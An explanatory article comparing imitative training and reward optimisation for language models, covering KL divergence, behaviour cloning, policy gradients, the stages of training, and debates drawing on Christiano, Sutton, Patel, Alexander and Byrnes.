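# Imitating text and optimising reward: how the training objectives of language models differ and where they blur

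## The two objectives and the stages of training

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to everything that might come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that developers adjust in small steps during training, using two different objectives. Imitative training raises the probability that the model gives to text its developers show it, such as web pages or expert answers. Reward optimisation changes the model so that its own outputs score higher on a reward, a number that a human rater, another model or an automatic check assigns to each output.

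Current assistants go through both kinds of training, and researchers disagree about how deeply the two differ. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that the field often treats them as distinct methods, although recent theoretical work ties them closely together. Much of the disagreement depends on whose text the training averages over and how much weight each text receives, which slogans such as "predicting the next word" and "trial and error" leave out. Both details are easiest to see in the formulas.

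### Text as a chain of probabilities

Models handle text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are often shorter than a word. The word "learning", for example, can be a single token but more commonly splits into "learn" and "-ing" (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). The vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 holds about 128,000 tokens. The network uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving positive numbers that add up to one.

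The result is a probability distribution over all tokens. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, therefore warns against the phrase "predict the next best word", because choosing a token is a separate step. The software usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities, often after adjusting them, then appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

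An answer y to a prompt x is therefore a chain of draws, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of everything before it:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The symbol π stands for "policy", a word from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives each possible output a probability for a given prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the US, and the answer "Washington, DC" consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95. The whole answer then has probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.51. Such products shrink quickly as answers get longer. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability below one in a billion. Training therefore uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For the three-token answer, −log π(y | x) is about 0.51 + 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.67.

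### The imitative objective

Imitative training looks for the parameters θ that make this average as small as possible:

L(θ) = average over the corpus of −log π(y | x; θ)

In pretraining there is no prompt, and y is a stretch of a document. In supervised fine-tuning, x is a question or instruction and y is an answer the developers have chosen for it. Statisticians call this procedure maximum likelihood, because minimising L makes the training data as probable as possible. Machine-learning papers usually call L the cross-entropy loss. L is a smooth function of the parameters, so calculus gives the direction to move them to reduce L. The developers compute that direction on a small random batch of text, take a small step and repeat.

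Minimising L also brings the model's distribution as close as possible to that of the data, in a precise sense. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Leave the prompt aside and write P(y) for the share of the data that text y makes up. Then

KL(P ‖ π) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / π(y)] = Σ P(y) log P(y) − Σ P(y) log π(y)

The sum Σ P(y) log P(y) is minus the entropy of the data, a measure of how varied the data are. It contains no parameter of the model, so training cannot change it. The remaining term, −Σ P(y) log π(y), is the loss L. The loss and the divergence therefore differ by a constant, so any model that minimises one also minimises the other.

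Suppose a question occurs many times in the corpus, with answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30%. A model that copies these proportions has a loss of 0.611, which is the entropy of the data and the lowest value possible. A model that gives each answer 50% has a loss of 0.693, and one that gives A 90% has a loss of 0.765. The objective therefore favours a model that gives B a probability of 30%, even if B is false. Aboulalaâ makes the general point that no term in the objective refers to the world, and that a high probability means a text is typical, whether or not it is correct.

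P also describes only the texts in the corpus, whereas developers want a model of the language at large. The objective does not guarantee that a model will generalise beyond the corpus. A lookup table of the corpus would bring the divergence to zero but be useless, because it would give every new sentence probability zero. According to Aboulalaâ, a network does better because it represents similar contexts by similar internal vectors, so what it learns in one context carries over to contexts that were not in the corpus.

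### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence changes when the two distributions are swapped, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Forward KL, written KL(P ‖ π), averages over texts from the data and grows when the model gives them too little probability. Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ P), averages over texts from the model and grows when the model produces texts that are rare in the data. Imitative training minimises forward KL. Usage varies, and Zeng and colleagues call the general formula "forward" whichever distribution comes first, so it helps to check which distribution the average is taken over.

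Take a prompt with two good answers, equally common in the data, and a residue of nonsense. The table compares two imperfect models.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Nonsense | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | – | – |
| Broad model | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Narrow model | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The broad model scores better on forward KL because it covers both good answers, even though three in ten of its outputs are nonsense. The narrow model, which rarely says anything wrong but has almost lost answer B, scores better on reverse KL. If the narrow model put all its probability on A, its forward KL would be infinite, while its reverse KL would be only 0.70. *TMPO* (2026) explains that an outcome present in the data but excluded by the model adds an infinite amount to forward KL and nothing to reverse KL. Researchers call forward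 KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

The direction of the KL divergence matters only when the model cannot match the data perfectly, since a perfect match makes both divergences zero. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) links the overly diffuse outcome of forward KL to models of limited capacity.

The choice between forward and reverse KL can also affect how well training works. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. The experiment swapped forward KL for reverse KL and left every other setting alone. On questions about news that the model did not know beforehand, accuracy was 38% with forward KL and 11% with reverse KL. On a tool-use task that the model could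 already do about a third of the time, the figures were 66.3% and 55.7%. Accuracy may have fallen most on the new facts because reverse KL weights each outcome by the student's own probability for it, and the student gives very little probability to a fact it does not know. The experiment used one small model, with settings carried over from the forward version, so the finding that forward KL did better is more reliable than the size of the gap.

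### Behaviour cloning and compounding errors

Training a policy by imitation is older than language models. In robotics and game playing it is called behaviour cloning. Researchers record what an expert does, such as a driver's steering or a player's moves, and fit a policy that predicts the expert's action from the situation, as they would fit any other classifier. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning and cites work by Pomerleau from 1988 for the wider field. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the corpus.

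A well-known weakness of the cloned policy is that it trains only on situations the expert got into. When the policy drives the car itself, a small steering error takes it to a part of the road where the expert never drove. With no example to follow, it makes further errors and slowly drifts off the road. Language models have the same mismatch between training and use. During training, a model predicts each token from the true preceding text, regardless of what it would have written, a practice that *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) identifies with behaviour cloning. When the model is used, it has to continue from its own output instead.

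Suppose a policy errs at 1% of steps. If it recovers immediately from every error, 100 steps contain one bad step on average. If it never recovers, every step after the first error is also bad, and 100 steps contain about 37 bad ones on average, whereas 10 steps contain about 0.5. Making the task ten times as long therefore produces about seventy times as many bad steps. For small error rates, the worst-case loss in performance grows with the square of the number of steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this quadratic growth to the learner's inability to get back on track after a mistake. A common remedy, the DAgger algorithm, lets the learner act and has the expert label the situations it ends up in. The same paper proves that in the worst case even free access to the expert does not help.

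It is much less clear whether this theory means next-token prediction must fail. Aboulalaâ gives a pessimistic estimate. If implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3% at each step, a 500-token text sampled without filtering will almost certainly contain at least one, and everything after it is conditioned on that error. This pessimism applies to the policy that never recovers, but a model trained on text in which people correct themselves can give some probability to a correction.

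Theory also gives grounds for more optimism. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) argues that the errors seen in practice probably arise because limits of architecture, data or optimisation make it hard to fit the distribution over whole sequences, rather than from a fundamental limit of next-token prediction. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs*, training with the logarithmic loss can avoid the amplification of errors entirely if some setting of the parameters reproduces the data distribution exactly. Realistically, no setting does, and then amplification can still be avoided in principle, but efficient algorithms can only partly avoid it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) suggests that compounding is milder where actions are discrete, as tokens are. In continuous control, as in robotics, it can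 be exponential, and no change to the learning procedure alone removes it. The example of the drifting car therefore illustrates the mismatch well but overstates its consequences for text.

### The reward objective

Reward optimisation replaces the corpus with the model's own outputs. Its objective is to make the expected reward as large as possible:

J(θ) = average of r(x, y), over prompts x and over outputs y drawn from π(· | x; θ)

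Here r(x, y) is the reward for giving output y to prompt x. If answer A in the earlier example earns a reward of 1 and answer B earns 0, the expected reward equals the probability of A, so the objective is highest when the model always answers A. Imitative training on the same question would settle at 70/30.

Computing J exactly would mean adding up the rewards of all possible outputs, and a vocabulary of 128,000 gives about 10⁵¹ sequences of just ten tokens. The reward may also have no derivative. A test suite, for example, runs a program and returns only pass or fail, which doesn't show what small change would bring the program closer to passing. Developers therefore can't use calculus in the usual way, working back from the score through the output to the parameters.

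A short piece of algebra gets round both obstacles. For a fixed output the reward is just a number, so the gradient of J (written ∇J, the direction in which J rises fastest) is the sum of r(x, y) · ∇π(y | x) over all outputs. Since ∇π = π · ∇log π, each term of the sum carries the output's own probability as a weight, and a sum weighted by probabilities is an average over samples:

∇J(θ) = average of r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x; θ), over outputs y drawn from the model

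This is the policy gradient, and REINFORCE is the simplest algorithm that uses it. The factor ∇log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled output more probable, and it is a sum with one term per token. The imitative gradient contains the same factor, and much of the debate about the two objectives concerns this resemblance. The factor r(x, y) sets how far to move, and a negative reward reverses the direction. The average is over the model's current outputs, so developers estimate it by sampling some outputs, scoring them and averaging. The checker only has to return a number and doesn't need to be differentiable.

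Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the name REINFORCE abbreviates the parts of the algorithm's update rule: a step size, a reward minus a baseline, and an "eligibility" term, ∇log π. The baseline can be as simple as the average reward of the batch. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can make the estimate less noisy. When rewards are 0 or 1, a wrong answer contributes nothing to the update without a baseline, but with one it changes the parameters to make that answer less likely.

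Data are on-policy if the current model has just produced them and off-policy if they come from any other source. RLHF Book's *Definitions* notes that work on preference tuning often also uses "on-policy" for outputs from an earlier checkpoint of the same model. Plain REINFORCE is always on-policy in the strict sense, so it trains the model on the situations that its own outputs lead to, which behaviour cloning never does.

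A language model trained by reinforcement learning usually gets a single reward for a complete answer, whereas robots and game-playing programs often get rewards at many steps. REINFORCE applies that single reward to every token, so a faulty step in a solution that happens to end correctly is reinforced as much as the good steps. The method can also reinforce only answers that the model actually produces. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and the developers sample 64 answers, then in more than 99% of cases every reward is zero, and so is the update. Reward optimisation for language models therefore starts from a model that imitative training has already made competent, whereas classical reinforcement learning often starts from a random policy.

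### The stages in order

Developers usually apply the objectives in five stages. Pretraining starts from random parameters and minimises the next-token loss over a vast collection of documents, more than 15 trillion tokens in the case of Llama 3. Midtraining continues with the same loss on a smaller corpus selected for quality or particular skills. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to chosen answers to prompts, which come from human experts or a strong existing model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then trains the language model to maximise its expected score from the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting point. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) maximises expected reward on problems that can be scored automatically, for example with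 a test suite or a known answer.

The model before SFT is called the base model, and it continues text even when the user wants an answer. The RLHF Book shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, and ended in fragments that resembled web page text. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later training stages, replied with two sentences giving Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

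The boundaries between the stages are partly a matter of convention. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes midtraining as the phase between pretraining and post-training (everything that comes later). Yet the main experiments apply it to a Llama model that had already learned to follow instructions. The RLHF Book counts midtraining among post-training techniques. Developers of leading models also tune them in several rounds, so an SFT stage may well follow a reinforcement learning stage.

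## The tests used to tell imitation from reward optimisation

The two objectives have different formulas, but several widely used methods fit neither neatly. Researchers apply at least five tests to classify these methods as imitation or reward optimisation, often without saying which test they mean. The tests agree on pretraining and nearly agree on RLVR, but they conflict on most methods in between. Some well-known arguments about language models arise because people apply different tests to the same method.

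### Five tests and seven methods

The most common test is what kind of training signal the learner receives. An imitating learner receives an example of what to output, while a reward optimiser receives a score for what it has already output. Unlike an example, which contains the answer that the developers want, a score of zero only rules out one answer, and the learner still has to find a better one.

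Another test is whether the training text comes from another source (off-policy), as is usual in imitation, or from the model being trained (on-policy), as is usual in reward optimisation.

Training methods also differ in how they assign credit. In next-token training, every position has its own target, so a text of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000 separate corrections, whereas a pass-or-fail reward is a single score for the whole answer.

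Some researchers distinguish the two by what a learner would do if training succeeded perfectly, rather than by the training procedure. On the question whose answers split 70/30 in the corpus, a perfect imitator would give the two answers in the same proportions, while a perfect reward optimiser would always give the higher-scoring one.

The last test is whether the training signal depends on what happens in the world. The next word in a corpus stays the same whatever the model predicts, but when a computer runs a program the model wrote, the result depends on what the program does.

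The table applies these tests to seven methods, including some that mix features of both objectives. In SFT on filtered answers, developers sample answers from the model, keep those that pass a check and train the model on them. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's text or probabilities. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of answers in which people preferred one, and raises the probability of that answer relative to the other.

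| Method | Signal | Source of text | Unit of credit | Ideal result | Depends on the world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Example | Corpus | Token | Match the corpus | No |
| SFT | Example | Experts or another model | Token | Match the chosen answers | No |
| SFT on the model's own filtered answers | Example that passed a check | The model, often an earlier checkpoint | Whole answer in the filter, token in the loss | Match the model's own passing answers | Only if the check does |
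| Distillation | Teacher's text or probabilities | Teacher or student | Token | Match the teacher | No |
| DPO | Preference between two answers | Usually stored answers | Whole answer | High reward, close to the starting model | Only through people's judgements |
| RLHF | Score from a reward model | The model | Whole answer | High reward, close to the starting model | Only through people's judgements |
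| RLVR | Score from an automatic check | The model | Whole answer | Best-scoring output | Yes, if the check runs something |

Pretraining and SFT count as imitation by every test. RLVR counts as reward optimisation by nearly every test, although a check that only compares an answer with a stored key depends on little besides the key.

Training on filtered answers is harder to classify, because the loss is imitative but the examples are selected by a score on whole answers. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 40% of attempts and by trial and error in 10%, and fails in the other 50%. The filter removes the failures, so a perfect imitator of the remaining answers would use algebra 80% of the time and trial and error 20%. A perfect reward optimiser would also never fail, but it could use the two methods in any proportion and still get full marks.

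When the student model writes the text and the teacher model supplies the probabilities at each token, distillation resembles reinforcement learning on only one test, because its data are on-policy. The training signal, the way credit is assigned and the ideal result are still those of imitation.

DPO resembles SFT by one test and RLHF by others. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* describes such methods as training on static preference data, so, as in SFT, the model doesn't need to generate text during training. Lambert explains that DPO optimises the same constrained objective as RLHF, from the same data, but without a separate reward model.

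Even the classification of RLHF is open to dispute. Its reward model predicts which answer people would prefer, so a confident falsehood that raters like can score well. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that RLHF implicitly performs imitation learning on the distribution of the preference data. A test based on the ideal result can therefore classify RLHF as imitation, while a test based on the training signal or the source of the text will classify it as reward optimisation.

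### Christiano on mimicry and maximisation

Before chat assistants existed, AI safety researchers considered whether an AI should copy a person or maximise a score. Paul Christiano discussed this choice around 2015 in a series of posts on the website Arbital. Arbital's *Against mimicry* describes a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. A maximising agent instead chooses whatever scores highest on some measure.

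Christiano saw a strong safety argument for the copycat. If it works, it never does anything its user wouldn't do, so it won't plan to take over the world unless the user would do so in its place. He also thought the obvious objections had answers. A person can't literally be in the machine's situation, but can operate the machine by remote control and so produce outputs in the same format. If the person is bad at the task, the machine can imitate a person who has help from another AI system. Imitation also doesn't exclude other techniques, since a system may use a planning algorithm to predict a person's plan.

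He thought a different problem was serious: people and machines have different abilities, and a machine that can't copy a person exactly has to approximate. His example is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a human. The human stacks them in about 3 seconds in 95% of trials, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. The robot takes 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the human does. Under many natural definitions of imitation, the robot imitates the human best by failing every time.

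The KL divergences support this. A robot that always fails has a reverse KL of log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. A robot that sometimes stacks slowly has an infinite reverse KL, because the human never stacks slowly. Forward KL is infinite for every robot that can't stack fast. But if each of these robots managed the fast stack by luck once in a million trials, forward KL would be 12.93 for a robot that fails in all other trials and 12.96 for one that divides those trials equally between failing and stacking slowly. A reward of 1 for each finished stack would reverse the ranking, giving the robot that always stacks slowly an average of 1, the human 0.95 and the robot that always fails 0.

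Language models can produce any sequence of tokens, so they don't face quite the same obstacle, but they may still be unable to work out which sequence a person would have written. Suppose a corpus contains many products like 1,234 × 5,678 = 7,006,652, always without the working, because the writers used calculators. A model that can't multiply such numbers in one step will imitate best by guessing a number of about the right size. Writing out the intermediate steps would be more useful, but on this corpus it would count as bad imitation, as the slow stack does.

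Christiano responded by falling back on maximising either outcomes or actions. To maximise outcomes, a system could infer a person's goals from their behaviour and pursue them. To maximise actions, it could choose the action a rater would score highest as a reproduction of the intended behaviour. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* develops a version of this idea, in which the system estimates how highly an overseer would rate each action after long consideration and takes the one with the highest expected rating. The quality of its decisions then depends on whichever is less able, the system or the overseer. In another Arbital post, Christiano wrote that an imitation learner takes the action its user would tell it to take, while an approval-directed agent takes the action its user would most approve of. RLHF is closer to the approval-directed agent, since it optimises predicted ratings.

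Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes keeping some of the safety of imitation by having the human do the task in a way that is easier to copy. Hugh, a human, and Arthur, a learner, both attempt the task, and Eva, an evaluator, guesses whose output is whose. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, and Hugh tries to pass for Arthur while still completing the task. If the task is stacking blocks, Hugh would presumably learn to stack slowly, and Arthur could then copy him.

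The scheme works only within what Christiano calls the "intersection" of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities, which can be smaller than it sounds. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can move, but Arthur can't learn to move in a way that Eva would mistake for Hugh's. Hugh must also understand Eva's judgements well enough to adjust to them. The advantage is that nobody optimises for any effect outside the guessing game, and all the effort to achieve the task comes from Hugh.

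Arthur receives a payoff of 1 when Eva guesses wrongly and −1 when she guesses correctly, so he learns from a score even though his aim is to match a person. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the same combination in a 2004 method by Abbeel and Ng, which uses reinforcement learning to imitate an expert directly. According to Christiano, the method can never outperform the expert and reproduces every quirk of the expert's behaviour that its features can measure. It can also fail as the block-stacking robot does. If a human player sometimes collects a star that the learner can't reach, the evaluator may treat collecting stars as a sign that the player is human. The learner then chases stars and scores few points in a game it could have played well.

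Christiano thought that imitation need not stop at human level, despite the common objection that it must, because the expert can use AI systems while giving the demonstration. He thought the main difficulty was that copying a person is often harder than reaching the person's goal by other means. He also noted that researchers tend to make imitation easier informally, by choosing tasks and methods that their systems can copy. Experts arguably do the same when they spell out every step of an SFT answer to make it easier for a model to learn.

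### Sutton on goals and ground truth

Richard Sutton, who helped invent policy gradient methods and won the 2024 Turing Award, gives most weight to whether a learner finds out what happens in the world. He argued this with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), saying that reinforcement learning is about working out what to do, whereas large language models mimic people.

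Sutton argues that reinforcement learning gives a learner a goal. The right action is the one that brings reward, so the learner can check any belief about what to do. He thinks text prediction has no goal, so nothing makes one continuation right and another wrong, which he calls a lack of ground truth. When Patel suggested that pretraining at least gives a model a good prior, meaning a sensible starting point for later learning, Sutton rejected the term because a prior has to be a first belief about some truth that the learner can later check.

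Patel replied that language models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton answered that this is not a substantive goal, because predicting a token doesn't influence what it will be.

Sutton also denies that language models have a model of the world, because they predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. Patel pointed out that a chatbot can predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton answered that the chatbot won't change if the actual reply is different, so it has made no prediction in the sense that matters for learning.

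The contrast between what people say and what happens doesn't fully hold for parts of a training corpus. Terminal logs record what a computer did after a command, and chess records show how an opponent replied to a move. A model that predicts the next token in such a text is predicting an event. Sutton's argument is stronger on the narrower point that the model didn't choose the command or the move, so it never tests its own guess about what would follow.

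Sutton made a partial exception for mathematics. When Patel brought up the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He compared this to planning, in which the rules are known and the task is to work out their consequences. In the physical world, a learner has to discover the consequences of actions by experience.

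Sutton thinks that animals learn from more than reward. The agent he described to Patel has a transition model, which predicts the results of actions. It learns this model from everything it senses, of which reward is a small but crucial part. Prediction is therefore central to his programme, but he objects to learning from examples of what to do. He told Patel that supervised learning doesn't occur in nature and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Patel answered that people learn skills such as seal hunting by imitating their elders, because nobody could work out all the steps alone. Sutton agreed but called this a small addition to trial-and-error and prediction learning.

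In 2026 he placed more emphasis on learning after release. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he objected that a language model's weights never change during its conversations with people. He called synthetic data a big mistake because the world is far more complex than any program that generates it. He was milder about prior knowledge. He said it need not conflict with learning, although in practice its supporters have tended to dismiss learning. He praised language models as a scientific breakthrough that covers perhaps a fifth or a quarter of intelligence.

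In a July talk, Richard Sutton said he would keep the word "model" for a transition model rich enough to answer questions such as "if I take this job, will I be happy?" (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*). A month earlier, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he had argued that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs. That objection fits pretraining better than RLVR, where a checker outside the model evaluates each output during training and the model learns from the result.

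### Patel's reply and what Sutton can answer

Patel continued the argument in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, where he calls imitation learning continuous with reinforcement learning. He describes next-token prediction as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, in which the model guesses the next token and receives a reward that depends on how well it predicted the true one.

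Sutton gave a good answer to a version of this claim in the interview, saying that a language model learns from training data that will never be available in its normal life. Training also continues from the true text after each guess, so the guess doesn't affect what comes next. Textbooks do count one-step problems, called bandits, as reinforcement learning, but a bandit learner finds out only how good its own choice was, while next-token training also reveals the correct choice. Whether the next-token and reinforcement learning updates are the same depends on how one defines the reward, but the data come from a corpus either way.

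Patel also argues, independently of the one-token claim, that developers could not have used reinforcement learning from scratch to train a model that solves olympiad problems or writes whole applications, because the model needed a reasonable prior from human data to get started. He compares human data to fossil fuel, which can run out and still be a necessary step towards what replaces it. He also cites AlphaGo, a Go program that learned from human games and became superhuman, although AlphaZero later did better without them.

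This argument is hard to answer on Sutton's terms. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, so copying people helps if it makes success more frequent, whether or not pretraining defined success. Sutton's better reply draws on history. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful, but that researchers who do so become attached to it and lose to those who use more scalable methods. AlphaZero supports him, but it learned a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is weak evidence about tasks where a beginner would rarely earn any reward.

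Patel concedes more to Sutton on how much a model can learn from reward. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he notes that a model trained on final outcomes learns about one bit per episode, and an episode may run to tens of thousands of tokens. Animals get far more information from their surroundings than just a final outcome. Patel suggests letting a model call supervised fine-tuning as a tool. The model would learn by imitation in an inner loop, and reinforcement learning in an outer loop would reward it for teaching itself well. He is unsure how well this would work.

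The complaint about frozen weights applies to RLVR as much as to pretraining, since both normally end before release. As developers usually apply them, all seven methods in the table fail the test of whether a system learns from the consequences of its actions while in use. Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton in 2026, named an exception in the Sequoia Capital interview. The coding company Cursor updates its autocomplete model with data from its users, which Javed counted as continual learning, though an inefficient kind. Developers could in principle update a deployed model with either objective, so the argument about continual learning is largely separate from the one about imitation and reward.

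### Alexander on the objective and the mind it produces

Sutton and Patel both draw conclusions about a system from how it learned. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that such conclusions often confuse the process that shaped a model with the computations inside it. "Next-token predictor" describes the process, and the computations may look quite different.

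Alexander's main comparison is with evolution, which selected humans for survival and reproduction. A person doing a sum doesn't think about reproduction, even as a distant goal, and a monk can decide on celibacy using a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction. The genome has no room for everything useful, such as a native language or a mother's face, so evolution produced brains that learn. He thinks their most powerful learning algorithm is predictive coding, in which the brain predicts its next sensations and adjusts itself when they differ. He matches evolution with the AI companies and predictive coding with next-token prediction. Ordinary thinking is one level further down, because the learning algorithm produces it.

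In a related point, Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay likens evolution to reinforcement learning. Evolution nevertheless produced animals that can also learn by imitation, whereas developers of language models start with imitation and add reinforcement learning later. In both comparisons, a broad criterion, fitness, led to learners that follow different kinds of rules.

Alexander supports his argument with research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts line breaks. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. The researchers found that the model tracks quantities such as its position in the line using helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. This is more elaborate than a table of which tokens tend to precede a break. The training objective rewarded accurate predictions but didn't prescribe this method.

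The example shows that a simple objective can produce an elaborate mechanism. It doesn't show that the mechanisms behind answers about biology or history amount to understanding. Researchers would have to examine those mechanisms to establish that. The comparison with brains is also incomplete, as Sutton would point out, because an animal's predictions are about a world that responds to its movements. Alexander himself accepts that different prediction tasks give humans and AI systems different strengths and weaknesses.

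His argument applies equally to reward. If training on prediction doesn't make a model think about predicting tokens, then training on reward doesn't by itself make a model think about reward or want it. All five tests classify training methods. Determining what a particular model is trying to do, if anything, requires separate evidence.

### Two hard cases from Byrnes

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes had to decide two hard cases when he argued that language models get their abilities mainly from imitation. He wanted to find out how much a model's abilities, the readability of its reasoning and its alignment depend on each kind of training, and he decided both cases on that basis.

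DPO is the easier case. Byrnes agrees with Arthur Conmy that it usually has more in common with imitation than with reinforcement learning, although people sometimes group it with RLHF. DPO trains on a fixed dataset, which supports their view because the model doesn't explore and can't discover an answer that nobody put in the data. The objective it shares with RLHF is evidence against their view. *All roads lead to likelihood* describes an algebraic equivalence between the two methods under particular assumptions about the reward model, and suggests that the differences seen in practice arise because checking an answer can be easier to learn than producing one. Byrnes's classification is therefore reasonable for explaining where new behaviour comes from, but less so for describing what the training would ideally produce.

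In the other case, one company trains a model with RLVR, the model's written reasoning ends up on the internet, and a second company uses that reasoning for SFT. The second company's training is imitation by every test in the table, since it has examples, text from elsewhere, a target for each token and a distribution to match. Byrnes nevertheless counts it as reinforcement learning, because the reasoning strategies in the text originally came from a search for reward.

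This verdict depends on where the text came from, which none of the five tests checks. It seems right for a question about the origin of abilities, since otherwise a company could have abilities learned through reinforcement learning classed as imitation by copying them into a new model. Considering the text's origin also makes pretraining harder to classify, because web pages now include answers and reasoning from models that went through RLHF or RLVR. A new base model that learns from those pages is partly imitating what earlier models learned from reward.

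## How far one objective can be rewritten as the other

The imitative gradient and the policy gradient share the factor ∇log π(y | x), but differ in where the outputs come from and how much weight each output gets. A few lines of algebra can change the weights and so put either gradient into the form of the other. Some researchers conclude that the two kinds of training are the same. Others have used the algebra to design new training methods, and the results of these methods help to show how much the rewriting proves.

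### Supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient

Take a prompt x for which the training data hold a single reference answer, y*. SFT moves the parameters along ∇log π(y* | x). Multiplying and dividing by π(y | x), a step that statisticians call importance sampling, gives the SFT gradient the form of a policy gradient:

∇log π(y* | x) = Σ π(y | x) · [1(y = y*) / π(y | x)] · ∇log π(y | x)

The sum runs over all possible outputs, and 1(y = y*) equals 1 if the output is exactly the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The weighting by π(y | x) again makes the sum an average over the model's own samples, and the reward is

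r(x, y) = 1(y = y*) / π(y | x)

*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives this derivation. Dividing the reward by the probability of the reference answer offsets the rarity of a match. If the model gives the reference answer a probability of 1%, one sample in 100 matches and receives a reward of 100. If the probability is 50%, half the samples match and each receives a reward of 2. The average reward is 1 in both cases, so SFT gives every example the same weight, whatever probability the model assigns it.

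Jiang and colleagues call this ratio a proxy reward and conclude that optimising a model with both objectives ultimately reduces to reinforcement learning. The algebra shows only that the two gradients agree at the model's current parameters, and no fixed reward gives the same objective over the whole of training. An ordinary reward depends only on the prompt and the output, while this one also contains the model's own probability and so changes with every update. The difference matters when the data contain more than one answer to a prompt. If 70% of the examples give one answer and 30% give another, SFT aims to reproduce that mixture. A fixed reward can't make the mixture the only optimal policy, because always giving the highest-scoring answer would do at least as well.

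Sun (2024) reaches a similar limit by another route in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. He considers replacing the forward KL of SFT with reverse KL, but computing reverse KL requires the expert's probability for texts that the expert may never have written. One way round this is to train a classifier to tell expert text from model text and reward the model for outputs that pass as the expert's, as Eva's guesses reward Arthur in Christiano's imitation game. A perfect classifier would supply a reward equal to the logarithm of the expert's probability divided by the model's, so the reward would again depend on the model's own probability.

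### Taking the division out

Wu and colleagues regard the division as a defect. When the model finds a reference answer improbable, the implied reward becomes very large, which they argue makes training unstable and causes the model to overfit rare exact matches. Their correction, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss on each token by the probability that the model currently gives that token, and treats this multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. Since π · ∇log π = ∇π, DFT follows the gradient of the reference token's probability instead of its log-probability, which SFT uses.

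A token's logit is the score that the softmax function turns into a probability. The formulas in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) imply that SFT raises the logit of a reference token with probability p by an amount proportional to 1 − p, while DFT raises it by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). At p = 50%, these factors are 0.5 and 0.25. At p = 0.1%, they are 0.999 and 0.001, so DFT barely raises the logit of a token that has a very low probability under the model.

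These numbers also weaken the argument about instability, because the SFT push on a logit never exceeds 1, however improbable the token. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) repeats the concern that dividing by a tiny probability gives unbounded variance, but that variance would arise only if developers estimated the gradient by sampling answers until one matched the reference. In SFT they already have the reference answer and compute the gradient from it directly. DFT mainly shifts weight from tokens to which the model gives low probability to tokens to which it gives moderate probability.

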